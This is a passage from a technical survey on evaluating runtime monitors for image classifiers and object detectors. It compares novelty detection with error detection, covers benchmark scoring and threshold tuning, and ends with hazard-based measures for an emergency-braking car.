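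The same kind of score did work on LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images, with an AUROC of up to 0.729. Advani and colleagues also varied how far the predicted lanes could be from the true ones before they counted a failure. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.75 metres cut the base rate of failures from 80% to 14%, while the monitor's AUROC stayed between 0.65 and 0.74. If a monitor is three times as likely to flag a failure as a success, 92% of the predictions it flags are wrong when the base rate is 80%, and 32% are wrong when it is 14%.

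## Tests that score novelty and error separately

The choice of test images can make a monitor look better or worse than it is, even if the researchers count every flag correctly. This easily happens when a test set contains both novel classes and misclassified images of known classes, because a single score then combines the ability to detect novelty with the ability to detect errors, and the two may be largely unrelated.

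### Withheld classes and pooled scores

Henzinger and colleagues create novel inputs by withholding classes. They train a network on the first k of a dataset's n classes, build the monitor from the same training images, and run both on test images from all n classes. They repeat this for different values of k, starting at 2. The withheld images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so the monitor can't detect novelty merely from a different camera or image style.

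As mentioned earlier, their plots pool the flagged errors on novel and known classes. On MNIST this makes little difference, because the networks rarely confuse known digits. On CIFAR-10, however, their networks' test accuracy on known classes ranged from 71% to 95%, depending on how many classes they had learned. Suppose the highest accuracy belongs to the network with two classes and the lowest to the one with nine, which is likely but not stated. The 10,000 test images then produce these wrong predictions:

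| Known classes | Wrong because the class is novel | Wrong on a known class | Share of all errors flagged by a perfect novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 2,610 | 28% |

In both rows, the detector in the last column flags every novel image and nothing else. Its pooled score still falls from 99% to 28%, because most errors in the second row are on images that aren't novel.

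The traffic-sign plots show a trace of this effect. The network that knew 19 classes made more wrong predictions in total than the one that knew 18, although it faced fewer novel signs. Henzinger and colleagues attribute this to its lower accuracy. The pooled score is a valid measure of error recall for that mix of images, but it doesn't isolate novelty detection, which was the purpose of their monitor.

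### Two verdicts for each input

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) score each of a monitor's decisions twice in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. The novelty score depends on whether the monitor flagged out-of-distribution images and accepted the others, and the error score on whether it flagged wrong predictions and accepted right ones. In their simulation, images arrive one at a time in random order, and a flag cancels the network's prediction.

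| Image | Monitor | Prediction | Novelty verdict | Error verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | flag | right | false positive | false positive |
| In-distribution | flag | wrong | false positive | true positive |
| In-distribution | silence | right | true negative | true negative |
| In-distribution | silence | wrong | true negative | false negative |
| Altered, class still known | flag | right | true positive | false positive |
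| Altered, class still known | flag | wrong | true positive | true positive |
| Altered, class still known | silence | right | false negative | true negative |
| Altered, class still known | silence | wrong | false negative | false negative |
| Novel class | flag | any | true positive | true positive |
| Novel class | silence | any | false negative | false negative |

The verdicts disagree in four rows, which cover the two cases described earlier: in-distribution errors and altered images that the network still classifies correctly.

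In the last two rows, Ferreira and colleagues make an exception for novel classes. They count a flag on an image from a novel class as correct whatever the network predicted, because it is unsafe to accept a prediction about a class the network wasn't trained on. If the class really is novel, the exception changes nothing, since the prediction can't be right.

The exception could matter for one test, which uses German traffic signs as familiar images and Belgian ones as novel. The two countries share many signs, including the stop sign, so a network trained on German signs could label a Belgian stop sign correctly. Flagging that sign would still count as a success under the exception, but it would be a false alarm if the test scored only whether the network's label was wrong.

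### Results for the box monitor

Ferreira and colleagues built 79 test sets from the German and Belgian traffic-sign datasets and CIFAR-10. Three of them pair familiar images with novel ones from another collection. The rest contain familiar images altered by noise, simulated weather, severe sensor faults or adversarial attacks. The classifier was a LeNet, a small, early type of image network, with about 100,000 parameters.

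They attached three monitors to the network in turn. One reconstructed the input image and flagged it if the reconstruction was poor. Another was a version of the box monitor. The third, ODIN, adjusted the network's confidence and compared it with a threshold. The table below shows the box monitor's novelty verdicts on the three pairs. Its last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Novelty recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Share of test images that were novel |
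|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.24 | about 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.20 | about 18% |
| German signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.82 | about 80% |

The monitor caught most of the novel images, but it also flagged most of the familiar ones. The precision of 0.82 in the last row is only slightly better than chance, though it is much higher than the other two. Flagging images at random would have given about 0.80, because four in five test images were novel.

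Ferreira and colleagues prefer a measure that such a mix can't inflate so easily, the Matthews correlation coefficient. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The coefficient is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. The box monitor scored 0.23, 0.11 and 0.15 on the three pairs. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy snow or fog, it had a recall of 1.0 but also flagged every unaltered image, so its coefficient was 0.

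To measure the effect on the whole system, Ferreira and colleagues computed a Matthews correlation for the classification of in-distribution images, with and without each monitor. All three monitors lowered it. The box monitor, at the best settings they found, lowered it from 0.96 to 0.64 on German signs and from 0.74 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10. They say they expected a loss, and this test mainly shows the harm a monitor does, because an accurate network makes few errors on in-distribution images for the monitor to catch. But a drop of a third on German signs is large for a system that will mostly see familiar images.

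### Whether these were the original boxes

The monitor in this benchmark differs from the one Henzinger and colleagues designed, whose boxes have one dimension for every watched neuron. Their paper shows some boxes in two dimensions, but only as an illustration. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions before drawing the boxes. They tried what they call a simple projection and two standard data compression methods, PCA and ISOMAP. The LeNet's last hidden layer has 128 neurons, so projecting to two dimensions discards most of the information the original monitor would have used.

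A box with two dimensions should miss more novel images than one with 128, but also raise far fewer false alarms, because an activation has fewer ways to fall outside it. The earlier bound on false alarms, roughly 2dk/n for d dimensions, k clusters and n recorded inputs per class, is less than 1% for two dimensions, five clusters and the several thousand CIFAR-10 images available per class.

Under the novelty verdict, flags on misclassified familiar images also count as false positives. A correlation of 0.74 on ten equally common classes corresponds to an accuracy of about 77%, so even if the monitor flagged every misclassified image, its false-positive rate should have been about 24%. The reported rate was 72%, so something other than the boxes must account for most of the false alarms. The network may have produced noticeably different activations on its training images than on new ones,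 or the projection may have placed new images poorly.

The false-positive rate also varied between tests, although it depends only on the unaltered familiar images and so should stay about the same whichever novel or altered images are used. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.72 in the test with novel classes, 0.92 with attacks and 1.0 in the tests with snow and fog, which suggests that the monitor's settings differed between tests.

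The benchmark is therefore weak evidence for or against the original box monitor, but the benchmark's scoring method doesn't depend on these details. Ferreira and colleagues mention the lack of larger networks as a limitation.

### A perfect novelty detector that misses errors

Guérin and colleagues also scored monitors against both targets. Their in-distribution data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but finer-grained) and SVHN (house numbers). They combined the test images of each with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three contained novel classes from other collections, three contained the original images brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks. Using the resulting 27 test sets with two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

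Before testing any real monitor, the researchers simulated one that flagged exactly the out-of-distribution images, which was possible because they knew which set each image came from. They then checked how many wrong predictions those flags caught.

On novel classes, this perfect detector had a median error recall below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were all on in-distribution images, and every prediction it flagged was wrong. Under covariate shift and adversarial attacks, its recall was even lower, and many of the predictions it flagged were correct.

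No real monitor can identify out-of-distribution images better than this detector, so the errors it misses result from targeting those images, not from poor monitor design. But the number of missed errors depends heavily on the test images.

### How the test mix sets the result

Let s be the share of test inputs that belong to novel classes, and let e be the network's error rate on the remaining, in-distribution inputs. The network is wrong on all the novel inputs, which are a share s of the total, and on a further (1 − s)e. A perfect novel-class detector flags only the novel inputs, so its error recall is

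s / (s + (1 − s)e).

The ResNet that Guérin and colleagues used to illustrate brightness changes has an accuracy of 0.937 on CIFAR-10, so e = 6.3%. The recall of a perfect detector is then:

| Share of inputs from novel classes | Error recall of a perfect novel-class detector |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

Test sets often contain about as many novel images as familiar ones, and at that ratio a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the network's errors. The same detector catches half of the errors when about 6% of inputs are novel, and 14% if one input in a hundred is novel in operation. The headline median, which is below 0.93, would therefore be much lower if the same experiment used rarer novelties.

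Novelty detection is a better substitute for error detection when the network makes fewer errors on familiar data and novel inputs are more common. With an in-distribution error rate of 0.1% instead of 6.3%, a perfect novelty detector would catch 91% of the errors even if only 1% of inputs were novel.

For covariate shift, the formula needs the network's error rate on the shifted inputs, e′, and s becomes the share of shifted inputs. A perfect shift detector has an error recall of

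s e′ / (s e′ + (1 − s)e),

and the share of its flags that are justified is e′. At brightness factor 3, which Guérin and colleagues used in this experiment, the ResNet was wrong on 44.8% of CIFAR-10 images. In an even mix of original and brightened images, the detector would catch 88% of the errors, and 55% of its flags would be false alarms. If a shift is harmless, so that e′ equals e, the recall is simply s. The detector is then no better at finding errors than flagging the same number of inputs at random, even though it recognises every shifted image.

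### Rankings change with the target

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors on the 54 scenarios. Two used activations from the last layer before the output, one with boxes and the other with Mahalanobis distance. The remaining four computed a score from the network's outputs, either the highest softmax probability or a related "energy" score, each with and without ReAct, a method that caps unusually large activations.

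They compared the monitors in pairs, using a statistical test that checks whether one monitor's advantage is consistent across scenarios. The rankings differed between the two targets. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall of the six when scored on wrong predictions, but not when scored on out-of-distribution images. ReAct's benefits were also more visible with errors as the target. A designer who selected a monitor by its novelty results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

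The box monitor gives a yes or no answer, but the other five need a threshold, which Guérin and colleagues set to the value that gave the best F1 score. Finding that value requires the labels of the test images, which a designer wouldn't have. The best threshold may also differ between targets, so some of the change in ranking may come from the thresholds rather than the monitors. The 54 scenarios also reuse the same three collections and two network designs, so they are not 54 independent pieces of evidence.

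Even if researchers score only errors, changing the mix of test images can reverse the ranking of two monitors. In an invented example for the network with a 6.3% error rate, monitor A flags 95% of novel images and 20% of ordinary mistakes, while monitor B flags 70% and 60%, respectively.

| Share of inputs from novel classes | Error recall of A | Error recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 69% |
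| 1% | 30% | 61% |

A is better when more than about 9% of inputs are novel, and B is better below that. Someone relying on a benchmark with an even mix would choose A for a system in which B would catch twice as many errors.

### The wider dispute about failure detection

The dispute over whether to detect novelty or error extends well beyond activation monitors. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline was used to detect both, but *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes several research fields that rarely compare their methods despite sharing a stated purpose.

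Jaeger and colleagues' main criticism of out-of-distribution detection is that, in most papers, researchers claim to detect a classifier's failures but label images only by whether they are outliers, regardless of whether the classifier gets them right. Research on misclassification mostly uses test images from the training distribution, so it omits the shifts that cause many failures in practice. Jaeger and colleagues want researchers who claim to detect failures to test whether their methods detect the classifier's errors under many kinds of shift.

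They propose the area under the risk–coverage curve as a common measure. Coverage is the share of predictions that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Moving the threshold from accepting everything to accepting almost nothing traces the curve, and the area under it is the average risk, so lower is better. A monitor with only a yes-or-no output gives a single point instead of a curve. For example, the digit monitor from the previous section has a coverage of 92.3% and a risk of 0.40% at γ = 0.

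With this measure, no method they tested beat the simple softmax scores across the whole range of shifts. Methods from out-of-distribution detection were the best mainly on novel classes that looked very different from the training data. Their comparison included Mahalanobis distance, which, like an activation monitor, compares internal activations with those from training. For a vision transformer, the average risk was:

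| Test images | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, familiar images | 0.19% | 0.47% |
| BREEDS, unseen subtypes of known classes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| SVHN, with some digits withheld from training | 14.7% | 12.4% |

The distance score was better on withheld digits and worse on the other two tests. BREEDS contains photographs in broad categories, and the test in the middle row is like showing a classifier trained to recognize apes a species of ape that was not in its training data. The network can still predict the correct class, so an unusual activation is less reliable evidence of an error.

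Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding often worsens the softmax score's results. Confident networks produce probabilities so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of them to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. On CIFAR-10, using 64-bit numbers raised the transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. A new monitor can therefore seem to beat the softmax score only because researchers computed that score with too little precision.

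Defenders of out-of-distribution benchmarks reply that the benchmarks were never meant to test failure detection. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers to detect novel classes, defines the aim as finding classes absent from training. It counts images under covariate shift as in-distribution because the classifier ought to handle them. This definition answers part of the criticism, because it no longer rewards a monitor for rejecting a correctly classified car at night. But it also counts a monitor as correct if it raises no alarm when the network mistakes a cyclist in fog for a pedestrian, since the cyclist belongs to a known class.

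Other researchers have responded to flaws in existing benchmarks by building better ones. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that covariate shift affects detection results more than new classes do. If the novel images come from another collection, a monitor may react to their style instead of their content. The paper therefore splits ImageNet's own classes into known and novel ones, with closely related classes on opposite sides of the split. This is a larger and harder version of withholding digits. It measures novelty detection more cleanly, but it doesn't measure how many in-distribution errors a monitor misses.

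Li and colleagues doubt that better benchmarks can fix novelty detection, because a network's activations often lack the necessary information. For mild covariate shift, they prefer networks that handle the change to monitors that flag it. They also show that the two aims can conflict. Training a network to be uncertain on a collection of unrelated images improved its detection of most novel classes but lowered its accuracy on shifted images from known classes by more than 10%, a loss that a test of novelty detection alone would miss.

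*TASTE* (2026) keeps the term "out-of-distribution detection" but classifies shifts as benign, harmful or adversarial, based on their effect on the task. Its tests include rotated images because rotation can greatly reduce accuracy while hardly changing an image's overall statistics.

Most of this disagreement disappears once researchers state what a monitor is for. A monitor used only to collect images of unknown objects for later training needs only a novelty score. When the monitor decides whether a vehicle acts on a prediction, researchers have to count errors, including those on familiar images. Ferreira and colleagues note in their later survey that the same test images can serve both purposes.

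### A protocol that keeps the targets apart

A sound test divides its images into groups before computing any score, and reports the share of each group that the monitor flags:

| Group | What the flagged share measures |
|---|---|
| In-distribution, prediction right | false alarms in normal use |
| In-distribution, prediction wrong | detection of ordinary mistakes |
| Covariate shift, prediction right | false alarms caused by harmless change |
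| Covariate shift, prediction wrong | detection of mistakes caused by the shift |
| Novel class | detection of novelty, and of the errors it causes |

The two covariate-shift rows need a separate entry for each kind of shift, since a monitor may handle fog well and blur badly. For the novelty target, researchers compare the share of novel images flagged with the share of in-distribution images flagged. Jaeger and colleagues recommend leaving in-distribution errors out of that comparison, because including them would either raise a monitor's score for accepting them or obscure its result on novel classes. The table still reports those errors in their own row.

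The report should also state how many images each group contains and how often the network is wrong, so that readers can calculate precision and recall for the mix they expect in their own system. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of correct in-distribution predictions, 30% of wrong ones and 80% of novel images, and the network's in-distribution error rate is 6.3%. If half of the inputs are novel, the monitor's error recall is 77% and its flag precision is 98%. If 1% are novel, recall falls to 37% and precision to 59%. The figures for the half-novel mix are accurate, but publishing only those would mislead readers about the monitor's performance in most vehicles.

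Recall on in-distribution errors is hard to measure precisely because an accurate network makes few of them. With the digit classifier's 119 errors, a measured recall of 30% has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 630 errors, the margin is still about ±3.6 points. Researchers can add thousands of novel images, but they can collect more in-distribution errors only by labelling more ordinary images.

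The test images must also be independent of those used to train the network and build the monitor. Dario and colleagues split their landing images by runway, because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would leak training data into the validation set. Their 2,212 test images show 79 runways that appear in neither the training nor the validation data. They also made 15 altered versions of each test image, using five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, and tested these in a separate experiment. If they had pooled the two sets, the altered images would have made up 94% of the total and dominated any average.

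Novel classes differ in how hard they are to detect, so a test should include some that resemble the known classes and some that don't. Whether a dataset counts as similar depends on the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the distance between datasets with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They found that SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is at a medium distance from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet, which has more classes. A report of results on "far" novelties should therefore name both the training dataset and the novel one.

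Designers should fix thresholds, box sizes and other settings before they see the test results. They can do this using only in-distribution images, for example by choosing the threshold that flags 2% of correct predictions on a held-out set. This approach is realistic but can work badly. When Ferreira and colleagues set ODIN's threshold from training images alone, the monitor flagged at least 99% of the familiar German signs in the tests with novel classes.

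Researchers can instead tune the monitor on some out-of-distribution images and test it on others, but they often take both from the same collection. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much this inflates the results. They fitted detectors to a network's activations, then tested them either on new images from a collection used for fitting or on a collection excluded from it. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a linear detector reached an average AUROC of 0.945 on collections used for fitting but 0.747 on excluded ones, below the 0.808 of a score that needed no fitting. The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections.

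The inflation was greater for more flexible fits. Lee and Kang found none when they tuned a single constant on a validation collection and tested on different collections. A designer can therefore safely use a validation collection to set one number, such as the factor that enlarges every box. Anything more flexible needs to be tested on collections that were not used for fitting.

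## Building and tuning a monitor to catch errors

Box and pattern monitors store no examples of errors, but designers can still use known errors when building them. The simplest way is to leave misclassified training images out of the record, as both original designs do.

### Leaving out misclassified training images

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this helps. They drew one box per class, first around all the training images and then only around those the network had classified correctly. Over the 54 scenarios described earlier, mean error recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while mean flag precision stayed at 0.68. The gain is small but consistent, with a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ in a paired test.

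They conclude that the monitor catches more errors "without discarding additional valid predictions", which can't be quite right. Leaving out images can only shrink a box, so it can only add flags. The same paired test also found a significant drop in precision, which rounding hides. If we treat the averages as a single test with 1,000 errors, the tighter boxes catch 20 more errors and raise roughly 10 to 25 more false alarms. This is still worthwhile when a missed error is clearly worse than a false alarm.

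A few images can matter this much because one vector with extreme values can move many of the box's limits at once. In the two-neuron network, adding the misclassified input (0.5, 0.55) to the five recorded for class B makes B's box cover about ten times as much of the region where the network predicts B. Even slight changes add up in larger layers, where widening each of 40 ranges by 5% multiplies the box's volume by seven.

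Misclassified images are often outliers of this kind. Guérin and colleagues mapped the activations for CIFAR-10 in two dimensions. On the map, the correctly classified images of a class form a compact cluster, and many of the misclassified ones lie far outside it. They warn against relying on such maps, so they also ran the experiment.

### Limits that outliers move less

A designer can keep the outliers and choose limits that depend less on them. The Gaussian monitor in Cheng and colleagues' tutorial records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's values and treats μ ± κσ as the normal range. It flags an input only if more than a set number of neurons have values outside their ranges.

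Suppose a neuron has produced 1,000 normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest, which sets a box's upper limit, will be about 3.2. One outlier at 10 raises that limit to 10, but raises a Gaussian limit with κ = 3 only from 3 to about 3.15.

However, the monitor may flag inputs it was built from, so the first guarantee of the box monitor no longer holds. With κ = 3, a neuron whose values are normally distributed falls outside its range on 0.27% of ordinary inputs. If 40 such neurons were independent, at least one would fall outside its range on 10% of ordinary inputs, but three or more would do so on only 0.02%. The monitor therefore tolerates a few violations.

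A Gaussian monitor checks each neuron separately, while boxes around clusters also capture which values occur together. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods and builds its monitor from correct predictions only. The stated motive is that networks can be wrong even when highly confident.

A monitor can also use misclassified training inputs to set its bounds directly. The tutorial describes a monitor that selects neurons whose values before the ReLU are always positive or always negative for a class, then chooses bounds that exclude the values from misclassified inputs. It flags an input if too many neurons have values outside these bounds.

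### Boxes for wrong predictions

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* builds additional boxes from the network's wrong predictions. The monitor groups these boxes by predicted class and checks a new vector against both kinds of box for its predicted class.

| In a box for correct predictions | In a box for wrong predictions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
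| yes | no | accept |
| yes | yes | uncertainty |
| no | yes | reject |
| no | no | reject |

The monitor rejects exactly the inputs that an ordinary box monitor with the same boxes for correct predictions would flag. The additional boxes only turn some acceptances into "uncertainty". They could also distinguish between the last two rows, which the monitor currently rejects alike. A vector in the third row resembles known errors, while one in the fourth resembles nothing on record.

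The paper's worked example shows how overlap arises. A small network correctly assigns four inputs to class 1, with the vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). It also assigns two class 2 inputs to class 1, with the vectors (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correct vectors would contain the whole box around the two errors, so the monitor would return "uncertainty" for any new vector resembling those errors. The paper instead splits the correct vectors into two clusters, each with its own box. The error box lies in the gap between them, and the monitor rejects any vector that falls there.

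Finer clustering helps to tell apart the two causes of overlap mentioned earlier, because it removes overlap caused by coarse boxes, as it does here, while overlap caused by poor separation by the network tends to persist. But a lack of overlap proves little when the clusters are tiny. According to the paper, the abstraction is pointless if a cluster contains only one vector.

The experiments used a digit classifier with 99.24% test accuracy and 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings. For most classes, the monitors gave no "uncertainty" verdicts or stopped giving them with finer clustering. Monitors at the output layer raised few false alarms but missed many inputs they should have rejected, though finer clustering reduced the misses. Choosing a clustering setting for each class gave a better F1 score than using one setting for all.

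These results mostly measure novelty detection. The test combined 10,000 digits with 10,000 pictures of clothing, which were the novel inputs. The classifier was 99.24% accurate on the digits, so it misclassified 76 of them. Clothing pictures therefore outnumbered misclassified digits by about 130 to 1, and a monitor could miss all 76 errors with almost no effect on its score.

### Too few errors to learn from

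The digit classifier also made very few errors on its training data. Its accuracy was 99.76%, which leaves about 144 errors among 60,000 images, or 14 per class. By the argument used earlier for correct predictions, a new error of the same kind falls outside a neuron's range built from 14 errors with probability 2/15, or 13%. A single box over ten independent neurons would miss 76% of such errors. Real neurons are not independent, and clustering changes the figure, but 14 examples are too few to cover the ways a network confuses other digits with a 7.

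The ResNet-34 used by Guérin and colleagues has the same problem, because it made only 127 errors on its training images. It makes errors far more often on new images. Its test accuracy is 93.7%, so a designer would find about 127 errors in 2,000 new labelled images. Those errors should also be more like the ones the network will make in operation. However, the designer has to reserve these images for the monitor and can't use them to train the network or test the finished system.

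### Setting the threshold

Labelled errors also help with tuning. A monitor that outputs a score needs a threshold above which it flags an input, much as a pattern monitor needs a value for γ. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) tested whether designers need examples of a threat to choose a good threshold for detecting it.

The study used the same image datasets, network designs and out-of-distribution sets as the 54 scenarios, and applied four monitoring methods, including boxes. It treated each of the nine out-of-distribution sets for a dataset as one threat, and used each in turn as the target. It set the threshold on one of four collections of labelled images, then measured how well the monitor detected wrong predictions on a separate mix of ordinary images and images of the target threat.

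| Images used to set the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| ordinary images and the target threat | best |
| ordinary images only | best choice if the threat is unknown |
| ordinary images and the eight other threats | no overall gain over ordinary images only |
| ordinary images and all nine threats | no significant difference from leaving the target out |

Knowing the threat in advance therefore helps, and tuning the monitor on other threats doesn't make up for not knowing it. In the study's example, a broad mixture of threats includes some images that look very unlike the training data but are still classified correctly, and others that look almost unchanged but are misclassified. This spreads out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, so the resulting threshold suits no particular threat. The researchers suggest that a narrower group of threats, close to the expected one, might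 work better, but they did not test this.

A dataset limited to ordinary images still includes some that the network misclassifies. A network with 92% accuracy misclassifies about 400 of the 5,000 images in half of the CIFAR-10 test set. A designer needs the labels that identify these errors even when no threat data are available.

The result also qualifies Lee and Kang's finding that one tuned constant carries over to new image collections. They judged detectors by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A score can keep ranking inputs well under a new threat while the old threshold becomes too strict or too lax.

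The choice of what to optimise matters too. The researchers began with the F1 score, but in 116 of 864 experiments this produced a threshold that flagged every test image. If 80% of the tuning predictions are wrong, flagging everything gives an F1 score of 0.89, which is hard to beat. They then tried two remedies. One was to balance the numbers of right and wrong predictions before computing F1. The other was to use the geometric mean

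√(error recall × share of correct predictions accepted),

which is zero for a monitor that flags everything. Balanced F1 caught more errors, and the geometric mean rejected fewer correct predictions. With ordinary images only, the geometric mean was the better choice overall. It also caught more errors than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions, at the cost of more false alarms.

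### Monitors trained on labelled errors

With enough labelled errors, a designer can train a second network to recognise them from the activations. This is easier with object detectors because they fail more often than digit classifiers. Yatbaz and colleagues' detector missed at least one object in 3,040 of 22,507 training scans. The inputs to their monitor are the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of each channel (one map of activations across the scene) in the monitored layers.

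As reported earlier, this trained monitor had a higher AUROC than a score based on distance from familiar activations. It also raised fewer false alarms when both were set to catch 95% of the scans with missed objects, flagging 76% of the error-free scans compared with the distance score's 87%. When set to catch 50%, the trained monitor flagged 24% of the error-free scans. At 99%, every trained version flagged more than 90% of them.

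The detector's highest confidence score gave an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects to detect confidently. A missed object may also produce no detection, and so no confidence score to check.

Retraining a monitor can change how many errors it catches at a fixed threshold. Yatbaz and colleagues trained their best monitor three times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was only 0.003 for AUROC but 10 percentage points for error recall at a threshold of 0.5. A designer would have to set the threshold again after each retraining.

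This problem is much worse in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026). The detector treats the activations at five points in an image classifier as a signal and extracts frequency and other features from it. It is trained first on ordinary misclassifications, then on shifted images and adversarial attacks. Its mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.79, but the three runs scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one of them did no better than chance.

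Even the good runs are weak evidence. Arunan took both the training errors and the test errors from the validation set and doesn't report keeping them apart. The highest softmax probability, used for comparison, scored only 0.505, although Jaeger and colleagues measured 0.949 for a different network on the same dataset. A baseline that close to guessing suggests a fault in the test. Removing the frequency analysis behind the paper's main hypothesis also raised the AUROC of the first run from 0.909 to 0.958.

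### Familiar errors and new ones

A monitor trained on errors learns which activations accompanied past failures, but new kinds of failure may not resemble them. Yatbaz and colleagues trained and tested on different scenes, but they used one dataset and one detector, so their results don't show how the monitor would perform with another sensor or in another country. The threshold study gives reason for caution, because even a single threshold tuned on eight threats did not transfer well to a ninth. A monitor with hundreds of thousands of fitted parameters has more ways to depend on the failures it was trained on.

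Novelty monitors have the opposite weakness, as the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues illustrates. They compared a box monitor built from correct detections with a monitor that doesn't use the network at all. The second monitor flags an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) or amount of edges is unusual compared with the training data. The shares below are calculated from their results.

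| Test images | Network wrong | Box monitor: errors flagged | Box monitor: correct flagged | Image monitor: errors flagged | Image monitor: correct flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 20% | 20% | 8% | 20% | 19% |
| medium fog | 26% | 22% | 12% | 76% | 79% |
| heavy noise | 82% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the image monitor flags right and wrong predictions at nearly the same rate, so it doesn't identify which images the network will get wrong. It is useful because it flags more images in conditions where errors are common. In heavy noise it flags every image, and the network gets four out of five of them wrong.

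The box monitor picks out errors on unaltered images, where 38% of the predictions it flags are wrong, compared with 21% for the image monitor. In heavy noise, it flags correct predictions far more often than wrong ones, probably because it checks one activation vector per detected runway. If the noise prevents the network from detecting any runway, the monitor has no vector to check and raises no flag.

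Since the two monitors react to different things, they catch mostly different errors. On the unaltered images, using both monitors and rejecting a prediction if either flagged it caught 35% of the errors instead of 20%, but it also rejected a quarter of the correct predictions.

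## From detected errors to avoided hazards

Catching a wrong prediction makes a vehicle safer only if the vehicle then does something less dangerous than acting on that prediction. It might stop, slow down, switch to another sensor or hand control to a person. Ferreira and colleagues treat this response as a separate part of a monitor's design, and note that most research covers only detection. In one of their examples, an emergency brake should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. Stopping for every object a sensor picks up would make the car much less useful.

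The response also determines which errors matter. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) considers a car that brakes whenever its object detector finds something. If the detector reports an object that isn't there, the error is harmless as long as the image also contains a real one, because the car should stop anyway. Confusing one object with another is harmless too. The harmful errors are braking when no object is present and detecting nothing when one is.

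### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that take the response into account. They give every situation a safety reward, which is very low if the vehicle hits someone, and a mission reward for progress on its task. Adding up the rewards for everything that happens after a prediction gives a safety return S and a mission return M. Averaged over the inputs the system can expect, the measures are:

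Safety Gain = S(network with monitor) − S(network alone)

Residual Hazard = S(perfect network) − S(network with monitor)

Availability Cost = M(network alone) − M(network with monitor)

Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains. They add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network, so any increase in Safety Gain reduces Residual Hazard by the same amount. Availability Cost is the useful work lost.

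Nobody can calculate these returns exactly for a car in a city, so evaluators approximate them on labelled test data. The simplest approximation treats all errors as equally dangerous, and assumes that a flag on an error removes the danger completely and that a flag on a correct prediction costs only availability. For n test inputs, the measures then reduce to counts:

Safety Gain = flagged errors / n

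Residual Hazard = accepted errors / n

Availability Cost = flagged correct predictions / n

In this form, Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the base rate. Error recall is Safety Gain divided by the base rate, and flag precision is Safety Gain divided by the sum of Safety Gain and Availability Cost.

A low Availability Cost may only mean that a monitor rarely flags anything. Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors for a CIFAR-10 classifier on test images with altered brightness. One monitor read the classifier's own activations, and the other read features from a separate network trained to reproduce images. The activation-based monitor had the lower Availability Cost, 0.154 against 0.304, which they attribute to its access to information about the classifier's predictions. But its Safety Gain was 0.074 and its Residual Hazard was 0.251, so about 32% of its flags were on errors,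 the same as the classifier's overall error rate. Flagging as many images at random would have worked as well. Of the other monitor's flags, 38% were on errors.

### A braking car and a landing drone

Guerin and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to compare counting errors with counting accidents. In the simulated scenario, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency brake stops the car if a detector finds a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. A monitor can also trigger the brake. It checks only the contrast of the camera image and whether detections are consistent from one frame to the next, so it isn't an activation monitor. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

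| What counts as a hazard | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a detector error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| an accident | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

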